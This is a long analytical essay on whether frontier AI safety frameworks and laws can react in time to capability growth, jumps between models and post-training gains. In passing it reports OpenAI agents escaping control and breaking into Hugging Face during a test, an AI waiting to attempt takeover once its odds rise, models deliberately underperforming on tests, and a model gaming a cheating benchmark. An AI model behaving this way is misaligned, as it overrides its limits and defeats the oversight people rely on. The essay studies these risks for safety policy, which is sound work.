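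Karnofsky is probably right about incentives. But if a company sets targets according to what it can achieve, those targets depend on how much time it has. The faster capability grows, the less the company can build before the next dangerous level, and the lower its targets will be relative to what the danger requires. Under the old policy, the danger was meant to determine the safeguards, which would then determine the pace of development. Karnofsky doesn't claim that the new policy solves this problem. He writes that neither version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and he doesn't believe such a policy will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's short pauses later that year are only weak evidence against this.

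Critics worried that Anthropic had invited a race to the bottom by being the first to openly give up its commitment to pause. Karnofsky replied that a company with little interest in safety would have dropped its promise anyway once it became burdensome, and that it is better to change course on principle than to wait until the last possible moment, which he thought might come fairly soon. If he is right, nobody should have counted the pause commitment as a safeguard.

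Version 3.0 was the largest retreat of this kind, but there were earlier ones. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted more time to draw out the models' abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months. The reason was a good one, since rushed tests miss things, but the change also added about 90 days to the worst-case response time. In the same month that Anthropic put its third-level security into effect, it used version 2.2 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this security had to stop. The company called this a minor revision. Karnofsky writes that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have.

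OpenAI's 2025 revision shows a related problem, which is that one company's standard can fall as soon as its least careful competitor releases a riskier model. OpenAI's first framework had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new one, OpenAI might release even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praised the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together but described the result as not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

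Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noted that OpenAI published the revision right before releasing a major model, o3. He also objected that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable threats. This limit matters a good deal if capabilities grow quickly, because OpenAI has to recognise a new danger, measure it and write it into the framework before any rule applies to it.

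Companies have tightened their rules too. In 2025 Anthropic added new thresholds and promised to reconsider them whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards, and in 2026 it gave its oversight trust the power to approve outside reviewers. These changes are a small burden compared with a pause. The clearest case of a more burdensome change is the monitoring OpenAI introduced after a break-in, which requires a fifth more computing.

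A relaxed rule may well be better than the one it replaces. One way to judge is to ask whether the danger behind the requirement has shrunk. When Anthropic stopped promising security that could keep governments from stealing its models, governments had not become worse at stealing, and a stolen model would have been just as dangerous. Anthropic did revise its rules before capability passed them, as the third premise of the incremental defence requires, but it was no closer to providing that protection.

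### The pace of the law

Legislation might fix a weakness of voluntary frameworks, which is that companies can quietly relax them. But passing a law is slower than revising a voluntary framework, and existing laws let companies decide most of what the rules require.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the law's deadlines. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

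The European Union's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. These duties concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, and the EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The delay shows that a legislature can respond to missing preparations by postponing requirements, though it has little bearing on catastrophic risk as such.

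| Legal timetable | Length | Growth in that time if capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report, California | 15 days | 1.1-fold |
| Summary of internal risks, California | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| Review of company frameworks, California | 1 year | 8-fold |
| New York's start after California's | 1 year | 8-fold |
| EU delay for high-risk uses | 16 months | 16-fold |

The reporting duties are fast enough to be useful, but the parts of the law that determine who must do what are on a yearly cycle at best. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, from 1 January 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Someone will still have to act on those recommendations.

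The definitions in California's AI law will need the most attention. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that threshold is fixed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the computing needed for a given capability has often halved about every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold one year later with about 40 percent less computing and fall outside the law.

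Senate Bill 53 also requires developers to follow frameworks whose contents they largely choose. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show compliance, and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could presumably loosen those practices without breaking the law.

The summer's incidents exposed another gap in the law. The events that developers must report include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but an agent that breaks into another company without hurting anyone doesn't clearly qualify. In August, less than eight months after the law took effect, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

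Scott Singer and a dozen co-authors describe the dilemma legislators face in *Trust but Verify*, a report the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. They see Senate Bill 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules, and don't think it should be the last law on the subject. California still has to strengthen its capacity for testing and assessment, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

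This is the incremental defence applied to a state, and it has the same weakness. If lawmakers take a year to act on a finding, the models they regulate will by then be about eight times as capable as those studied, and the lead will have changed hands about seven times.

California has been quick by the standards of legislatures. In September 2026, about a year after enacting Senate Bill 53, it passed two laws on independent auditing (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for further measures, including baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and the authority to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These measures were still only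 recommendations 120 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is about the time AI capability takes to double.

The shutdown authority would depend least on fast revision, because the state would not have to rewrite it whenever models improve. Officials would still have to recognise an emergency in time to act, and Singer and his co-authors say California has yet to build up the capacity to assess such systems.

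## Large capability jumps from one model to the next

The worked example has so far treated capability as something that grows a little every day. But developers test particular models, and a new model can be much better than the last one. Suppose that one model scores just below the warning level and its successor comes out *j* doublings higher. By the time testers see the first warning, the successor has already used up *j* doublings of the safety margin, so the time left before danger is

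(*m* − *j*) × *d*.

With a margin of two doublings and a doubling time of 122 days, a jump of 1.5 doublings leaves half a doubling, or 61 days. The developer in the example needs 30 days to decide and 60 to build safeguards, so it would finish 29 days late even if it tested the new model as soon as training ended.

| Size of the jump | Time left | What the developer can still do in time |
|---|---|---|
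| 0.5 doublings (1.4-fold) | 183 days | Decide and build safeguards, with 93 days to spare |
| 1 doubling (2-fold) | 122 days | Decide and build safeguards, with 32 days to spare |
| 1.5 doublings (2.8-fold) | 61 days | Decide and pause |
| 2 doublings (4-fold) | None | Nothing |

If *j* reaches *m*, the first sign and the danger arrive together. The pace of growth then has no effect on the warning time, because zero doublings take no time at any value of *d*. Slower progress would lengthen the time between models without giving any more warning.

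This is the worst case, since the earlier model is just below the warning level. If it were a whole doubling below that level, the next model would have to jump three doublings to skip the margin.

Worryingly large jumps seem to happen. The developer in the example can absorb about 1.3 doublings and still build its safeguards in time. METR's estimated time horizon rose by about the same amount with Claude Opus 4.6, from about five hours to about 12. But METR's confidence interval for that model is wide. If the older estimate was right, the jump was between 0.1 and 3.7 doublings, so it could have been trivial or far more than the developer could absorb.

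### Why the decisive warning might not come

Several researchers at or close to MIRI think that warnings will fail just when they matter most. Yudkowsky argued in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people won't agree that AGI is near until it has arrived. The social part of his case draws on a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm gets people moving, he argues, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

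The other part of Yudkowsky's case is that evidence about AI will always be open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess took less general intelligence than they had thought. He also thinks experts can't see far ahead. He once asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years, and only two answered. One cited a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which programs then scored 50 to 60 percent, and was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Within a few months, researchers had reached about 70 percent.

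One reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that lands on 1. If AGI needs one more insight that could come at any time, years without that insight are little evidence of how close AGI is.

Another reader had a good answer to the social part of the argument. People leave the building when an alarm rings because they have practised since childhood. It might therefore be possible to pick a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and train people to respond to it. An if-then commitment is an attempt to do this. A company that has already promised to act at a certain test result doesn't have to persuade everyone that a model is dangerous.

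OpenAI's restrictions on its own work on Astra show that this can work. But in the same year Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, and Karnofsky expected governments to see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence was ambiguous. Yudkowsky's argument therefore seems stronger when applied to governments than to a company that has already committed itself. Practising a response to a warning also helps only if the warning comes before the harm has spread, and a large jump prevents that.

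### Before and after

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make another argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the period they call Before, AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist its makers' attempts to change it. In the period they call After, it would succeed if it tried. Developers can learn from their failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work on the first attempt in the second.

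The book's online supplement, quoted in a discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, explains this with a co-worker called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so you have learned little about what he would do if he commanded the army.

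This argument applies whether capability jumps or grows smoothly. As one participant put it, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." The argument does assume that a system behaves differently when it has a real chance of winning. Another participant described how smooth growth could then lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once the estimate reaches 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days and then tries to take over. Testers who looked only at its behaviour would have seen no trend before the attempt.

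Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, replied that nobody will promote Bob from mock dictator to dictator in one step, and that companies will release many generations of Bobs into jobs of growing responsibility. For these earlier generations to give no warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He added that there would be many copies from several companies, so some would probably give themselves away. He expects failures to get larger as capability grows. People might explain these failures away, but he says humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

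So far, the events of 2026 fit Barak's prediction. OpenAI's agents got out of control inside the company's network before they broke into Hugging Face. But they were trying to finish a task and made little effort to hide. An AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would behave differently. Another participant warned that if developers train against every misbehaviour they see, the observed rate will fall to zero and look like progress, whether or not they have fixed the cause. Claude Fable 5.2's misleadingly good score on a cheating benchmark is a small example of how this might look.

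Barak and his critics disagree about whether the last step is like the ones before it. Barak imagines a long series of problems, each much like the previous one, so that solving the first hundred is good preparation for the next. His critics think making models hard to jailbreak, for example, is a different problem from making them safe once they could seize power. A framework can be usefully revised many times if Barak is right, but if his critics are right, the last step will be untested however gradually models approach it, and a wider safety margin would not change that.

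### MIRI's charge of overconfidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises the frameworks on more practical grounds. The essay appeared in a MIRI series but represents only their own views. They reviewed five frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and compared developing frontier AI to walking through a minefield. In this analogy, companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some research better detectors, but they make almost no allowance for mines they will fail to detect.

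In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change, but Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows how often that is. They argue that OpenAI was hoping a 1.5-fold increase would never produce a dangerous capability. They make the same complaint about Google DeepMind, which assumed that an alert would go off before a model reached a critical level. They add that models may deliberately underperform on tests, so a low score is least trustworthy after a large jump in capability, which is also when it matters most.

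Jumps leave fewer chances to catch a dangerous ability that one round of tests has missed. Suppose that each round has a 10 percent chance of missing such an ability. If growth is smooth and a model line goes through two rounds between warning and danger, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent, assuming the misses are independent. A jump that leaves time for only one round raises the chance to 10 percent. The 1 percent figure is probably too low, because the second round is likely to share the first round's blind spots.

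Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers for the chance that they miss a capability, the chance that a safeguard fails, and the risk they are willing to accept. Karnofsky had argued that good estimates of this kind were not yet possible. They reply that a company should give a number even if it is a guess, and update it later. They have a point, since a company that continues training has in effect already judged the risk acceptable.

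Anthropic's 2025 precautionary rule partly answered the criticism, because the company could act before testers found a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues praise this approach but note that it covers only the dangers on Anthropic's list. Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the danger well enough, which is a weak reason to make no provision for it.

### How often technologies jump

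Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, listed several reasons people expect a massive jump in AI. Software can improve greatly through a single insight, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, and intelligence may have simple ingredients.

AI Impacts (2015) looked for similar jumps in other technologies and had covered 38 trends by its last update in 2021. Its researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to each trend's past data, extended it, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. They called a discontinuity large if it represented more than a century of progress, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

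"Discontinuous progress in history: an update" identifies ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. The atomic bomb was among the most extreme. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The true share for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. On average, a trend had one such discontinuity every thousand years.

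Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

These results are less reassuring for a framework than they look. The margin of two doublings in the worked example equals 244 days of progress, and a result four years ahead of trend is six times that. The researchers were looking for jumps of decades or centuries, but a jump of eight months would leave a developer with no warning.

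*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also looks at how the jumps came about, which may be more useful to a developer than the number of jumps. Some happened when steady growth crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year after year, but this had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner.

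Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, when they cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump, because a missile has to fly extremely fast to travel that far at all. Dangerous AI capabilities may jump in a similar way. A novice may get little help from a model that can explain every stage of a weapons project except one, and much more from the next model if it can explain that stage too.

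Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a relatively sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it. If it holds for AI, a developer who has just seen a jump should expect a shorter doubling time as well as a smaller margin.

### How a smooth total can hide a sudden skill

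The frequency of discontinuities also depends on what is measured. In Grace's data, trends in the features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. AI researchers have long argued about a similar difference between a language model's overall performance and its particular skills.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. Nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' results. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that many of these jumps were only apparent and resulted from how researchers scored the tests.

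A model's score on a task can rise sharply even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 1 percent of the time. That rises to 12 percent at 90 percent accuracy per step, 36 percent at 95 percent, and 82 percent at 99 percent.

Testers can measure progress on the individual steps of a task and see a rise in capability coming. But the danger can still jump, because someone who completes only some of the steps in building a weapon doesn't have a working weapon. An all-or-nothing score may therefore match the harm better than one that gives partial credit.

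The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports later work finding that changing the scoring did not remove every jump. One remaining kind appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that near the scale at which an ability emerges, these runs fall into two groups, one that has the ability and one that doesn't. If three of ten runs score 100 percent and the other seven score 0, the average is 30 percent, a score that no individual model received.

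Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when this happens during training. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), with ten random starts for each size and copies saved at many points in training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the small models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run. In the run shown in the paper, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies.

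Researchers traced a jump in ability between two versions of a model to attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on when it predicts the next one. When they copied the new patterns from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the ability. This is convincing evidence that the patterns caused the jump, but the method couldn't warn a developer before a jump happened, because the researchers needed the later version to know which patterns to copy. The experiments also tested simple skills in models far smaller than today's frontier models, so skill at making weapons may not appear in the same way.

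The experiments do show how overall progress can look smooth while single skills appear abruptly. An index might average 1,000 skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. If each skill arrives on a random day of the year, models will have about 500 of them after six months, give or take 16, and the index will climb in almost a straight line. Someone watching it could tell that two or three new skills arrive each day, but not when the one dangerous skill will arrive.

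This matters for capability thresholds because each one usually concerns a single skill or a small group of skills. In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI’s cognitive capabilities" behind the public's alternating moods about AI. He has watched this increase from the inside for years, and the steady rise of Epoch's index broadly supports his account. But his evidence covers only the skills that researchers can measure. In the same essay, he describes AI systems as unpredictable and says that dangerous behaviour might develop in training without showing up in tests or small-scale use.

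ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how quickly scores on one benchmark can rise. It puts models into unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The best score at its release was 0.50 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. Astra got this score with the software setup that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons, and it scored much higher with another setup the same day.

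During those months, Epoch's index kept rising at close to its usual 14 points a year, so someone who saw only the index would have noticed nothing unusual. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from March, seen alone, might have suggested that models had made little progress. An alert set at 10 percent would have given no early warning if Opus 5 had been the next model tested, since it scored three times that.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous skills, and its percentages don't translate into doublings of a dangerous skill. The rise from 0.50 to 30.16 percent may partly reflect developers' efforts to do well on a prominent new benchmark. It also wasn't a single step, because other models came out between these three. But a developer that tested only every six months could have missed all the steps in between.

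### What a developer can still do

A developer can try to predict capability jumps before training a model. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to forecast risks, and Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that it would, "where appropriate", assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training. Collman and colleagues credited Google DeepMind for this but thought it still relied too heavily on its tests.

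Forecasting works best for familiar skills. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) describes programs trained to predict how well models would do on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The predictions were more accurate when the training data included results from similar tasks or models, and they were often too high. Sometimes the programs predicted an emergent ability that did not appear. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a company that keeps preparing for dangers that don't arrive will probably start ignoring its forecasts.

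The results on random emergence suggest a better method. Larger models learn a skill more reliably, so a developer could train ten small models, then ten of the next size up, and count how many have the skill. If two of the first ten have it and four of the second, larger models will probably learn it, though no one can predict when a particular run will. This method works only for skills that small models sometimes learn and that can be tested safely. Developers can't use it at full size, because nobody will pay for ten frontier training runs.

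Tests during training are more dependable. If a new model will be two doublings better than the last one, eight evenly spaced tests would split the jump into steps of a quarter of a doubling, and the developer could stop at the first warning. Tests help less with a skill that appears all at once. Baherwani and colleagues had model copies saved every 1,000 steps for most of a 143,000-step training run, or every 0.7 percent of the run, and still found leaps between neighbouring copies. Testing that often in a 100-day run would mean a test about every 17 hours.

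Such frequent tests would have to be automatic and quick, and they would detect the skill only after it had appeared. Detecting it then is still useful when the danger is misuse, because a terrorist can't use a model that is available only inside the company unless someone steals it. It is much less useful when the model itself might be dangerous, because the model could cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

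The third option is to restrict how people use a new model at first. The developer can give it to a few trusted users, limit its access to tools and the internet, and remove the restrictions as evidence comes in. This part of the incremental defence copes best with jumps because it doesn't require anyone to predict them. The developer assumes that each new model may be more capable than its tests suggest. The restrictions have to apply to the developer's own staff and experiments too. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had standards for releasing models and for protecting them from theft, but none for training them.

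Restricting access to a model also makes it harder to learn from small failures. Barak's argument relies on wide use of AI to reveal failures while they are still limited, and he considers it risky for a company without competitors to use its models only internally. A developer could compromise by widening access in stages. But if each stage lasts two months and capability doubles every four months, a new model will be half a doubling ahead by the time the developer has finished learning from the first stage.

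## Capability gained by using an existing model better

A model can become more capable after its initial training because people find better ways to use it. They can write a better prompt, connect the model to a search engine, let it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) on examples of one kind of task. None of these methods requires a new frontier training run, and some require no further training.

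A test score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, because it shows only what the model can do with the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers gave it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is really about "a testing configuration" if it leaves out these details.

Frameworks can easily miss such gains because better software around an old model adds no training compute and produces no new version to test. The software can also improve models already in use, which a developer may have tested and approved months earlier.

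### Measuring the gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of the size of these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Tom Davidson also built the takeoff model described earlier. A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a general knowledge quiz, so the paper expresses each gain as the amount of extra training compute that would produce the same improvement.

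Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a technique. Without the technique, a model would need more compute, *C′*, to reach the same score. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

Verification is one example. Researchers had a model generate 100 solutions to each maths problem, then used a fine-tuned copy to pick the one most likely to be right. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so verification improved the smaller model's results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took about 0.05 percent as much compute as the original training, although each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

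| Type of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Surrounding software | An agent that explores many approaches and learns from its failures | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
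| Choosing among answers | Verification | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Coding puzzles that the model writes and solves itself | More than 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it studied improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Far more organisations can afford to improve a frontier model than the very few that can afford to train one.

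Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the typical size was informative, which seems fair. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, which may come from tests chosen because they made the techniques look good. A high figure can also mean that extra training does little for a particular task. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning fell a lot when they used data from a different set of models. They also suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns.

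The measure doesn't work for tasks that a language model can't do without tools, however much compute goes into training it. In 2023, for example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware, and the resulting system could look up a procedure, write the code for the equipment and synthesise several substances.

### Reasoning models and longer thinking

The most important gain since then came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, applied Davidson's measure to o1. Epoch fitted a curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of doctoral-level science questions,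 GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it used. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to 100-fold.

Part of this gain required new training, though this probably added less than 20 percent to the original model's training. Using Anthropic's models, Epoch estimated that about half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer. If the two halves multiply, longer thinking alone was worth about a 3.2-fold increase in training compute, or 1.7 doublings. Epoch stresses that its data were sparse and that it had to guess which models shared the same base.

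Anyone with money can also buy longer thinking. In December 2024, the score of an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the first ARC-AGI test rose from 76 to 88 percent when ARC Prize lifted the model's compute limits, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

The UK AI Security Institute later studied this more thoroughly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran up to 12 frontier models on seven difficult tests with 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. When a model's working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and continued from there. It could also submit up to 999 answers to a problem, in some cases with feedback on whether each one was correct. The researchers kept the methods simple so that their results, too, would be a lower bound.

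The larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including mathematics and hacking. The improvement varied considerably between tests, but newer models usually made better use of a large budget than older ones. A test with a fixed budget may therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last. A developer that keeps the budget constant to compare its models could underestimate both how capable they are and how fast they are improving, which would make its *d* in the timing condition too long.

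### One model, two scores

The best-documented recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, the test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores, published on the same day, as 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what tools it can use, what it remembers and how it interacts with its surroundings.

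ARC Prize compares companies' models using the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the older parts.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
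|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run with the adapter also cost less than the 62.7 percent run without it ($18,817 versus $26,098). On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter.

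Astra probably gained nothing, and the standard harness merely kept it from using what it had already worked out. But that makes no difference to someone relying on the score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Although the lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its competitors, the higher one is a better guide to what a user could get out of it.

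OpenAI knew about these features before it released Astra, so the gap would have been more likely to mislead an outside tester than the company. But companies can also be slow to notice such gaps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts that in July the company was "puzzled" by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Enabling the same two features tripled those scores without any retraining. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted the use of such general-purpose settings as long as companies clearly report them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

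Sometimes the improvement comes from people who had no part in building the model. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testing window was so short that only one level of reasoning effort was tried. Four weeks later, NVIDIA reported that Opus 5 had completed all 183 levels of the test's public set using NVIDIA's agent software. The software keeps a lasting record of what the agent has learned, and a supervising program redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA had first used the software to speed up code for its chips, and added only a connection to the games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims almost the same result for Opus 5 with open-source software.

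NVIDIA warns against attributing the whole difference between 30 and 100 percent to its software, because the settings and the evaluation also differed. Teams can also study the public games in advance, unlike the semi-private ones that ARC Prize used. Even allowing generously for these differences, outsiders got much more out of Opus 5 within a month than its official score indicated.

### What a gain does to the safety margin

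If a new technique is worth *e* doublings of capability, it removes *e* from the safety margin as soon as somebody uses it, much as a jump between two models does. The time from warning to danger becomes

(*m* − *e*) × *d*.

Suppose the technique is worth one doubling in the worked example, where the margin is two and the developer needs 213 days to test, decide and pause.

| Doubling time | Time from warning to danger without the gain | With a gain of one doubling | Compared with the 213 days needed to pause |
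|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 414 days | 207 days | 6 days short |
| 122 days | 244 days | 122 days | 91 days short |
| 89 days | 178 days | 89 days | 124 days short |

The developer is now late at all three paces, even if it pauses. Testing every three months instead of every six would cut the 213 days to about 121, which is enough by only one day at a doubling time of 122 days.

Pausing is also less useful here than against growth from training. It stops the developer's next model from getting better, but people can still find better ways to use the current one. A model that has finished training has no doubling time of its own. Its margin stays at *m* until new techniques use it up, which might take years or a week. If *e* is as large as *m*, no margin is left, even if new models arrive slowly.

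Davidson's compute-equivalent gains don't fit directly into this table because doubling training compute is not the same as doubling METR's time horizon. But they can be compared fairly directly with Anthropic's original sixfold margin, which was in effective compute. A technique worth a fivefold increase in compute would leave a margin of only 1.2-fold, and one worth a 20-fold increase would exceed the margin. Only techniques that testers haven't already tried count against the margin, which is a good reason to try as many as possible.

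### What the frameworks require

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test with the best techniques available and keep a safety margin for future ones. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded one time in ten, and reached the alarm level if it passed half of the tasks.

Anthropic's 2025 policy was more detailed. It required the company to test a version of the model without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, additional software and expert prompting. A model passed only if it was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group without a large custom setup or confidential information. Staff also had to forecast informally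 how much elicitation would improve before the next round of tests.

The policy's six-month testing schedule for elicitation gains covered existing models as well as new ones, so Anthropic would eventually have caught a gain that came without a new model. But if outsiders had discovered such a gain four weeks after a test, as NVIDIA did with Opus 5, the next scheduled test would still have been about five months away. By using the word "surprising", Anthropic also acknowledged that the assurance doesn't cover surprises. These rules come from version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

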